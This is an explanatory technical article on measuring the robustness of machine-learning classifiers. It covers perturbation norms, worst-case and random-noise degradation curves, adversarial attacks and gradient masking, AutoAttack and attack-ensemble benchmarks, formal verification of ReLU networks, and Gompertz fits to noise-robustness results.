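# Measuring robustness by how outputs change with the size of an input perturbation, and what stability and Lipschitz smoothness add

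## What is being measured when output change is compared with perturbation size?

In machine learning, robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving the same answer, or the right one, when its input changes a little. Such changes happen when cameras add noise, sensors drift, or attackers alter files. A common way to measure robustness is to change an input by a known amount, record how far the output moves or how much performance falls, and repeat with larger amounts. Plotting the results against the size of the change gives a degradation curve. Two older ideas are closely related. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and control engineers call a system BIBO stable if every bounded input signal produces a bounded output signal. Before comparing any of these, we have to decide what the curve's two axes represent,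 and there are more options than one might expect.

### Inputs, outputs and the size of a change

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of d numbers and returns one or more numbers. For example, in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. A classifier returns ten scores, one per digit, and its label is the digit with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the scores from the label because the scores change continuously with the input, while the label changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary.

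A perturbation δ is a list of d numbers that the experimenter adds to the input x. Its size ε is its length under some norm, and most of the literature uses one of four. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that change (strictly, it isn't a norm, because doubling every change doesn't double the count). The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. If four pixels each get brighter by 0.5, the perturbation has size 4 under ℓ0, 2 under ℓ1, 1 under ℓ2 and 0.5 under ℓ∞.

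The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sizes of a change can differ greatly when the input has many dimensions. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) state in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that the ℓ1 size is at least the ℓ∞ size and at most d times that, where d is the number of dimensions. On an MNIST image, an ℓ1 budget of 0.1 allows one pixel to change by 0.1, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels to change by that much.

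The right norm depends on what one is worried about. For an attacker who disguises a malicious PDF by adding keywords to it, ℓ1 distance on keyword counts is the number of keywords added, which is a fair measure of the attacker's effort. For photographs, researchers mostly use norms as a rough stand-in for what a person would notice. Units also matter, since an ε of 8 on pixels that run from 0 to 255 is an ε of about 0.03 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. When the inputs are quantities of different kinds, such as a patient's clinical measurements, a common ε makes little sense until they are rescaled. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, scale the noise on each input by that input's standard deviation.

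Measuring the change in output also requires a distance. For a single score, this can be the difference between the two values, and for ten scores, the Euclidean distance between the two lists. For labels, the distance is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes.

### Three curves

The worst-case curve at one input x is

D_x(ε) = the largest distance between f(x + δ) and f(x), over all δ of size at most ε.

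The largest output change that a perturbation of size at most ε can cause is zero at ε = 0 and never falls as ε grows, because every perturbation of size at most 0.1 is also one of size at most 0.2. If the output is a score, this maximum usually rises smoothly. If the output is a label, it jumps from 0 to 1 when ε reaches the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the label.

The average-case curve replaces the search for the largest movement with an expectation:

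A_x(ε) = the average distance between f(x + δ) and f(x), over random δ of size ε.

A_x can never exceed D_x, but it can be far below it. Unlike D_x, it depends on a probability distribution over perturbations, so noise that favours some directions gives a different curve from noise that treats all directions alike. Many experiments use Gaussian noise and plot its standard deviation σ on the horizontal axis, but σ is not the length of the perturbation. Independent noise on d inputs has an ℓ2 length of about σ√d, so noise with σ = 0.1 on an MNIST image has a length of about 2.8. Comparing a noise curve with a worst-case ℓ2 curve therefore requires converting σ to this length first.

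Both of these belong to one input. The robust-accuracy curve summarises a whole test set:

Acc(ε) = the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly under every δ of size at most ε.

Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Each correctly classified input counts until ε reaches the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, so the curve shows how those sizes are distributed across the test set. A steep drop near 0.1 means that for many inputs the smallest such perturbation has a size of about 0.1. Göpfert and colleagues plot the complement, the share of inputs for which some perturbation within ε gives a wrong label, and call it the robustness curve.

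The average-case counterpart of robust accuracy is the probability that a label stays correct under random perturbation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained image classifiers. They average it only over test inputs that the model classifies correctly without perturbation, but compute accuracy under attack over all test inputs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. At ε = 0, the first is 100% and the second is the model's ordinary accuracy.

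### Moving is different from being wrong

D_x compares the new output with the old output, while Acc compares it with the truth, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A classifier that answers "7" to every image has a D_x of zero at every ε but is right about one time in ten. Brau and colleagues make the same point about proofs of robustness, which establish that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong at x can have such a proof and be just as wrong for the inputs around x. A perturbation can also move the output closer to the truth. If the true value is 12 and a regression model predicts 10, noise that shifts the prediction to 11 moves the output by 1 and halves the error. Levene and Harris define both quantities, the mean squared distance from the target and the mean squared distance from the unperturbed output, and remark that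 for small noise the error against the target may well fluctuate around its starting value instead of rising.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, describe three things a classifier's prediction on a perturbed input can be compared with: the model's original prediction, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the perturbed input. All three comparisons agree if the model was right at the start and the perturbation is too small to change the true label, but neither condition always holds. A large enough change can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7. A model that answers "3" before the change and "7" after it is correct both times, yet it fails both comparisons with the original. For a simple learning problem in which the model must find out which bits of a string matter, Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions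 sometimes gave significantly different bounds on how much perturbation the model could tolerate.

Comparing the output with the true label of the perturbed input is surely right in principle, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that this label is usually unavailable. Most experiments therefore use the original input's label and keep the perturbation size ε small enough that the label should still apply. That assumption becomes weaker as ε increases along every robust-accuracy curve.

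### Where the question came from

Interest in these curves grew out of computer security. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards.

Two papers from 2013 extended this comparison to neural networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, written in 2013 and posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They fixed a maximum distance from the original file and followed the slope of the detector's score downhill until they reached that limit. They then plotted the share of malicious files that the detector missed against the number of keywords the attacker could add, from 0 to 50.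 The plot is effectively a degradation curve, though it was not called one. A linear detector missed almost all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would produce it, whereas Biggio and colleagues chose a perturbation size ε and looked at the resulting score. For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a change that was hard or impossible to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

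This was surprising because larger random noise caused fewer errors. On one small MNIST network, crafted changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. In another test, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable to a person, and the classifier still got 51% of them right.

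Ordinary training still produces this gap. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 94.85% of the test images correctly, but 0.0% under the three strongest attacks in the benchmark. When they instead added uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, the images it had originally labelled correctly stayed correct 97.64% of the time. With noise of up to 0.12 per pixel, the figure fell to 47.07%. Sound measurements could therefore support calling this network either not robust at all or quite robust up to a point.

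### A linear score with 10,000 inputs

Even a linear model can produce this gap. One example multiplies each of the 10,000 entries of its input x by 0.01 and adds the results to get a score. A perturbation δ changes the score by 0.01 times the sum of δ's entries, whatever x is, so the curves are the same at every input.

The list of weights has ℓ2 (Euclidean) length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can move the score by at most ε. To reach that limit, the perturbation has to point exactly along the weights, which here means raising every input by ε/100.

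If δ has the same length ε but a random direction, the score still responds only to its component along the weights. The weights point along one of 10,000 perpendicular directions, and a random vector spreads its squared length about evenly over all of them, so this component is typically ε/√10,000, or ε/100, in size. The score is as likely to fall as to rise, and its average change is zero.

Under ℓ∞ every input may change by ε at once. If each change matches the sign of its weight, the 10,000 changes together raise the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε, though each alone raises it by only 0.01ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* against the view that adversarial examples must come from extreme nonlinearity in deep networks. If instead each input goes up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel and the score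 typically moves by about ε.

Suppose this score decides a label and, at some input, is 0.5 above the threshold. How large a change to the input would flip the label?

| Kind of change | Score movement at size ε | Size that moves the score by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, worst case | 0.01ε | 50 |
| ℓ2, random direction | about 0.01ε | about 50 |
| ℓ2, worst case | ε | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞, random signs | about ε | about 0.5 |
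| ℓ∞, worst case | 100ε | 0.005 |

For one model at one input, the answers range from 0.005 to 50. If the inputs are pixels between 0 and 1, then 0.005 is little more than one step of an 8-bit image. The three worst-case rows can all describe the same perturbation. If every input is raised by 0.005, the largest change is 0.005, the Euclidean length is 0.5 and the sum is 50.

The factor of 100 between random and worst-case ℓ2 changes in the example is √d, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this √d factor holds with high probability for any linear classifier, up to constants. (The constants are loose when the noise has a single random direction, so "about 50" in the table covers a fair range.) They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers with only slightly curved decision boundaries, and their estimates agreed well with experiments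 on deep networks. This explains much of what Szegedy and colleagues saw. Because nearly all noise points in directions other than towards the boundary, an image can lie very close to the boundary and still be safe from nearly all noise.

Changing the norm can change both the shape of a robust-accuracy curve and the ranking of models. Göpfert and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, switching norms only rescales the curve's horizontal axis. With a curved decision boundary, the shape can change as well. In their example, points lie on both sides of a parabola, all at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. Under ℓ2, all the points fail when the perturbation size ε reaches 1, but under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ they fail at different sizes, so no conversion factor turns the ℓ2 curve into either of the others. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 models under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and a different model comes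 first under each norm.

"Robust up to 0.5" therefore means nothing by itself. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) includes the missing information in its definition, which separately specifies the perturbed inputs allowed, the distance between inputs, and the change in behaviour that counts as failure. A robustness figure needs the same kind of information: the norm and its units, whether the perturbation was the worst of its size or a random one (and from what distribution), and whether the output was a score, a label compared with the old label, or a label compared with the truth. For the linear score above, "the label survives any change smaller than 0.5" is true under ℓ2 but false under ℓ∞, where a change about a hundred times smaller can flip the label.

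## How is the curve measured for worst-case perturbations?

One distance per test input is enough to draw a robust-accuracy curve across all perturbation sizes, without testing each size separately. This distance is the length of the minimum-norm perturbation, which is the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong label.

### From five distances to a curve

Suppose a test set has five images, and the smallest changes that produce a wrong label have ℓ2 lengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The 0 belongs to an image that the model gets wrong without any change. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of distances greater than ε:

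Acc(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of test inputs),

where d(x) is the length of the minimum-norm perturbation for input x. Here the curve starts at 80%, drops to 60% at ε = 0.2, to 40% at 0.4 and to 20% at 0.9, and reaches zero at 1.5. With 10,000 images the steps are too small to see and the plot looks smooth.

The area under this staircase equals the images' average distance. Each image adds a strip one-fifth high and as long as the image's distance, so the area is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.5)/5 = 0.6.

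Finding the distances is the hard part. For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 distance is the gap between the score and the threshold, divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. Deep networks have no such formula, so experimenters run search programs called attacks. Most attacks use the gradient, a list of how fast some measure of error rises as each pixel changes.

Fixed-budget attacks, which Biggio and colleagues used in 2013, look for the most damaging change within a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks, which Szegedy and colleagues used the same year, look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The best-known fixed-budget attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the error, and moves back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted region. Some minimum-norm attacks shrink the permitted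 region after each success and enlarge it after each failure, which keeps the search close to the decision boundary. Experimenters can also search for the smallest successful change by rerunning a fixed-budget attack at different values of ε and keeping the smallest value at which it succeeds.

### A failed search looks like a robust model

If an attack finds a wrong label at distance 0.7, then the smallest such distance is at most 0.7. Something closer may still exist. Every distance that an attack finds is therefore an upper limit, and the curve drawn from these distances lies on or above the true one. Here are two imperfect attacks on the five images:

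| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Attacks A and B each give a robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.5, but this agreement doesn't confirm the figure. A misses image 3 and B misses image 2, so keeping the smaller distance for each image lowers the robust accuracy to 40%. A third attack could lower it further but can't raise it, because adding a distance to a list can't increase its minimum.

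Running an attack with no limit on ε can expose a bad search. The attacker may then turn any image into any other, so every attack should succeed on every image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and one of them succeeded only 38% of the time on CIFAR-10 even without a limit. The failures in the other 62% of cases are failures of the search, not evidence that the models are robust. At an ordinary ε, this check isn't available, and a failed search gives the same number as real robustness.

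### Gradient masking

Many early defences (models trained or modified to resist attacks) scored well because attacks failed in this way. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless, so an attack that follows the gradient fails to find damaging changes that still exist. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can cause this: it may include a step that has no usable gradient, add randomness that makes the gradient noisy, or pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient explodes or shrinks to nothing.

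Gradients can also vanish because of rounding. If a two-class classifier gives an input scores of 3 and 1, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the second class about 12%. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 doesn't change the label of any input, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second class is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero at ordinary precision. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, depends on these probabilities, so its gradient also rounds to zero.

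In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the cross-entropy gradient of a published CIFAR-10 defence was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes no predicted labels, made PGD much more effective. On the full test set, the model labelled 81.30% of unperturbed images correctly. A cross-entropy attack reduced this only to 79.67%, while an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.16%.

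*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper introduced ways around each kind of masking.

A common test for telling masking from robustness compares white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, with black-box attacks, which see only its outputs. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does better, the white-box search has missed attacks available to it. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this pattern a strong indication of masking. The absence of such signs is much weaker evidence against masking. Researchers had started to treat a list of five typical symptoms as a sufficient test, but Popovic,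 Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some cases of masking don't show them.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that differ enough that one can succeed where another fails, and that need no tuning for each new defence. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, they halve the step and restart from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped increasing.

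One of these versions maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score by a gap between other high scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both gaps by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick in the two-class example no longer works. The other two attacks are FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

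Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a figure that the original evaluators needed 180 restarts to reach.

None of the four attacks would have been reliable on its own. One CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under two of the others; its own paper had reported 31.4%. On another model, the four attacks separately gave accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, and together gave 18.50%. As with the five images, even the strongest attack failed on some images where weaker ones succeeded. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and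 did not claim that it finds the worst case.

*RobustBench* (2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences by then, and that it listed both the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure for each, since other attacks sometimes do better than AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes *RobustBench* as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

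This was a big improvement on letting every team choose its own attack, but it also fixed ε. For CIFAR-10 the usual values are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, and each gives a single point on the curve. Two models' curves can cross, so a comparison at one ε may not hold at another. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three major conferences and found that 12 also gave results for only one ε. Only five examined a wide range, and three of those studied randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for each input anyway.

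### Scoring the attacks themselves

We can't tell exactly how much too high a measured curve is, because the true curve is unknown. Cinà and colleagues therefore used the lowest curve they could find in its place. They ran every attack they had on the same model and images and kept the smallest distance for each image, as in the last column of the table above. The curve from these distances is called the attack frontier.

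They then scored each attack by the area under its own curve, up to the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. A better attack finds smaller distances and leaves a smaller area. The score, which later work calls the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), is

AOI = (area with no successful attack − area under this attack's curve) / (area with no successful attack − area under the frontier).

In the example, the frontier reaches zero at 1.5. An attack that never succeeds would leave accuracy at 80% up to that point, giving an area of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The frontier's area is 0.6. Attack A's area is 0.66, counting its distance of 2.2 for image 5 as 1.5. Its AOI is therefore (1.2 − 0.66)/(1.2 − 0.6) = 90%. Attack B's area is 0.76 and its AOI is 73%.

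An AOI of 100% means that an attack did as well as the whole pool on every image. If the whole pool missed something, the index can't show it.

Even so, the scores show that these measurements can depend heavily on how an attack is implemented. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one pass through the network, either forwards to compute its outputs or backwards to compute the gradient. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for one of AutoAttack's PGD variants scored 90.9%, while the version in a popular software library scored 26%. The library's default was five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the original code did worse, scoring 36.2% under ℓ2, against 95.9% for another library's version with a different default loss. Two teams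 could therefore report using the same attack on the same model and draw very different curves. No attack reached 100% on average across models, which is an argument for combining them.

### Approaching the frontier with a fixed number of queries

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) asked which combination of attacks gets closest to the frontier for a given amount of computation. They attacked 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, though not every attack works under every norm. One was new, a version of AutoAttack's PGD that adjusts the permitted perturbation size as it runs. In addition to the ordinary runs, they aimed attacks at each of the nine most likely wrong labels and restarted most attacks from five random points. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries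 per image.

Running every attack gives the frontier but takes far too much computation for routine use, so the team built smaller ensembles. Starting with no attacks, the procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average AOI most per extra query, until it reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so an evaluator can begin with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. The team chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, where the average AOI differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

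They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack by AOI, which covers the whole curve, and by robust accuracy at the single ε that AutoAttack normally uses. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The table shows on how many of the 13 test models the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual ε, 4,000 queries | Usual ε, 12,000 queries |
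|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Under ℓ2, the ensembles clearly outperformed AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries, they lowered robust accuracy to 1.5 points below AutoAttack's on average, and on one ImageNet model they lowered it from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ1, they needed the larger query budgets to outperform AutoAttack. The comparison has no ℓ0 version of AutoAttack, but under ℓ0 the 12,000-query ensemble reached an AOI between 98.1% and 99.8% on every test model.

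AutoAttack still beat the ensembles by 0.2 points on average under ℓ∞, the norm most published defences are designed for, at the usual ε. It often needed fewer queries as well. On one ImageNet model it found a robust accuracy of 32.2% with 3,244 queries per image, while the ensemble was still at 33.1% after 12,000. Someone who only wants the standard ℓ∞ figure has little reason to switch from AutoAttack. But the ensemble's queries produce the whole curve, whereas AutoAttack has to be run again for each new ε.

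The whole-curve comparison also has a small bias against AutoAttack. The team ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines to get its curve. Wherever the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Under ℓ∞, most of the AOI differences are a few tenths of a point or less, so the ten wins out of 13 may be partly due to this bias. The ℓ2 result is more reliable because the direct comparison at one ε agrees with it.

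Extra queries can only lower a curve, so the team suggests a way to save money when testing a new model against an established one. They reject the new model and stop if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000. This is a sensible working rule but not a proof, because the established model's curve is also an upper estimate and an attack outside the pool might lower it.

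Unlike AutoAttack, the pool also has no attack that works without gradients. All seven attacks are white-box and follow gradients, and the paper acknowledges that they don't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients or contain parts without usable gradients. Every attack in the pool could fail against such a defence. The frontier would then be far too high, and an ensemble could score close to 100% while missing nearly all adversarial examples. The paper says black-box attacks could be added later.

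### Proof instead of search

Complete verification can settle whether a failed search missed a perturbation that changes the label. Given a network, an input and an ε, a complete verifier that finishes running returns either a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the label or a perturbation that does. It checks whether the correct class's score stays higher than every other class's score everywhere within ε of the input, in which case the label cannot change.

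Most verifiers exploit the structure of ReLU networks, whose units pass on their input if it is positive ("on") and output zero otherwise ("off"). Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, and finding the smallest gap is easy. But different perturbations switch different units. A method called branch and bound first computes a quick lower limit on the gaps that holds for every on–off pattern. If the limit is positive, the proof is finished. If it isn't, the verifier picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, computes a tighter limit for each, and goes on splitting the cases it can't settle.

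A verifier checks one ε at a time, but repeated checks can narrow down an input's radius by bisection. Suppose the radius is between 0 and 0.4. The experimenter runs the verifier at 0.2, and it returns a perturbation that changes the label, so the radius is below 0.2. At 0.1 it returns a proof that no such perturbation exists, so the radius is at least 0.1, and the next check is at 0.15. Each check halves the interval, which is less than 0.002 wide after eight checks. Doing this for every test input would give the true robust-accuracy curve to that precision, without the possibility that a stronger attack was missed.

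In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 networks trained on MNIST. They used a version of bisection that tries several values of ε in parallel and cancels runs that earlier results make unnecessary. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. *Robustness Margin*, related work by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, used values of ε from 0.001 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002. Even if every run finishes, this leaves a gap of one step between the largest size proved safe and the smallest size shown to fail, and runs that hit a time limit leave wider gaps. For CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results.

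The computation can be slow because a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on–off patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) presented an early verifier for networks of about this size that were intended for use on aircraft, and included a proof that the verification problem is NP-complete. For every known algorithm, the worst-case running time explodes as the network grows. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired some flaws in that proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

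Verifiers settle many cases quickly, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The survey *SoK* (2020) put the practical limit, for networks without special training, at about 10,000 units and six layers. Tools have improved since then, but time limits still affect the results. In the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition, the time limits for a whole set of problems could add up to at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). A full curve for 10,000 test images, with eight questions per image and one minute per question, would take one machine about 55 days.

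Verification also usually gets harder as the perturbation grows. *FocusBranch* (2026), a new verifier for ℓ0 changes, settled 99.8% of its test cases when three pixels could change and 86.6% when five could, with time limits of 30 to 60 minutes per case. Exact curves are therefore easiest to get near ε = 0 and tend to have gaps at larger ε.

A computed proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs, because computers round numbers. *SoK* cites two studies in which some complete verifiers that ignored rounding could be made to certify false claims. The competition rules award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for an incorrect one.

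For bigger networks, faster methods compute only a lower limit on the score gaps and leave an input undecided when that limit isn't positive, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains. Their curve lies on or below the true one, while the curve from attacks lies on or above it. The two curves sometimes nearly meet, as they do at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 for one MNIST model trained with such proofs in mind. Croce and Hein list a proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32% for this model and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

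## How is the curve measured for random noise and everyday corruption?

The experimenter can measure average-case behaviour without a search by picking a noise distribution, adding many random draws from it to the test inputs, and recording the error each time. The experimenter repeats this at each noise strength. This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity from random draws.

If a label flips in a share p of N independent draws, the standard error of that share is about √(p(1 − p)/N). With 1,000 draws and a flip rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, and four times as many draws would halve it. The estimated flip rate can be too high or too low, whereas a failed adversarial attack can only make a model look more robust than it is.

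The experimenter can report the mean error or a high quantile. Suppose 20 noisy runs over a test set give an error of 10 in 18 runs, 14 in one and 40 in another. The mean is 11.7. The 95% quantile is 14, because 19 of the 20 runs had an error of 14 or less. A reader can tell little from either figure about the run with an error of 40.

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) average the output change over perturbations drawn uniformly from all those of ℓ2 length at most ε. In high dimensions, nearly all of these draws have a length close to ε. With 784 inputs, for example, only about 0.04% are shorter than 0.99ε. They also replace the network with its linear approximation at each input. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it also makes the curve a straight line through the origin, which matches the real curve only near ε = 0. Finding where the real curve bends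 requires running the network at every noise strength.

### An error bound that holds 95% of the time

Levene and Harris did this for five small networks. They call a network θ-robust at noise strength σ if its mean squared error on the noisy test set is at most θ with probability at least 1 − α. The figure they report is the lowest such bound:

ρ(σ, α) = the smallest θ for which P(error on the noisy test set ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

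Setting α = 0.05 makes θ the 95% quantile of the error. Each trial adds fresh Gaussian noise to every test input, runs the network, and computes a single mean squared error for the whole set. The estimate of θ is the 950th smallest error from 1,000 trials. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any model.

The bound covers the average error over the test set, not the error on any one input. The prediction for one patient could be far worse than θ in every run if the other predictions were good enough to compensate. In a large test set, the random variation between individual draws also mostly averages out, so θ is close to the mean.

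Two of the five data sets are toy problems with one input and 31 data points each. One network predicts the US cancer death rate from the year (1990 to 2020), and another predicts flu vaccination rates from a position in an ordered list. Levene and Harris tested both networks on their training data. The other three data sets are classification problems: heart disease (237 cases, 28 inputs), breast cancer (569 cases, 30 measurements of cell nuclei) and MNIST, for which they used 1,000 test images. The networks range from two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units for heart disease to three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units for MNIST.

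For classifiers, they replace the mean squared error with a Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest). A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. They don't add noise to categorical inputs such as gender, because changing one would create a different case. They raise σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, where σ = 1 means noise as large as the input's standard deviation. They divide θ by the noise-free error, so a value of 2 on the vertical axis means the error has doubled.

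### The Gompertz curves

Levene and Harris fit each set of results with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to model growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here d is the floor, a is the ceiling, b controls the steepness and c is the σ at which the error rises fastest. The curve has three phases. The error first rises slowly, because the network behaves almost linearly under such small noise, until the "knee", where the curve bends upwards most sharply. Between the knee and c, the error rises faster and faster. Beyond c the curve flattens out, because the noise dominates the input and there is little accuracy left to lose.

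The table shows the results with noise added to every numeric input. Errors are multiples of the noise-free error, and the last column comes from setting σ = 1 in the fitted curves.

| Data set | Error doubles at σ = | Knee at σ = | Error at the knee | Error at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 0.408 | 17.6 | 94 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 0.260 | 6.8 | 52 |
| Heart disease | not by σ = 1 | 0.161 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
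| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| MNIST | 0.153 | 0.187 | 2.8 | 29 |

For cancer deaths, the years 1990 to 2020 have a standard deviation of about nine years, so the error doubles when the noise on the year has a standard deviation of about six months. At the knee of the curve, the noise has a standard deviation of more than three and a half years, and the squared error is 17.6 times its starting value. Treating the knee as the end of the safe range would mean accepting a typical error of 13 deaths per 100,000 people instead of 3.

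This follows from the formula, because a Gompertz curve always accelerates most about 7% of the way from its floor to its ceiling, which is where these knees lie. The fitted ceiling for cancer deaths is 242 times the noise-free error, and 7% of 242 is about 17. That ceiling is largely extrapolated, because the curve is steepest at σ = 0.97 and the experiment stopped at σ = 1, before almost all of the saturation phase. Levene and Harris recommend the doubling point for the two regression problems and the knee for the three classifiers, but the knee for breast cancer is at zero noise, so it gives no usable threshold.

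Every fitted curve has an R² above 0.99 (1 would be perfect), but the large errors at high σ dominate R², so R² can be high even when the fit is poor at low σ. At σ = 0, where the true value is 1 by definition, the MNIST curve gives 0.63 and the breast-cancer curve gives 0.88. The doubling points come from the same curves, so I would treat them as approximate.

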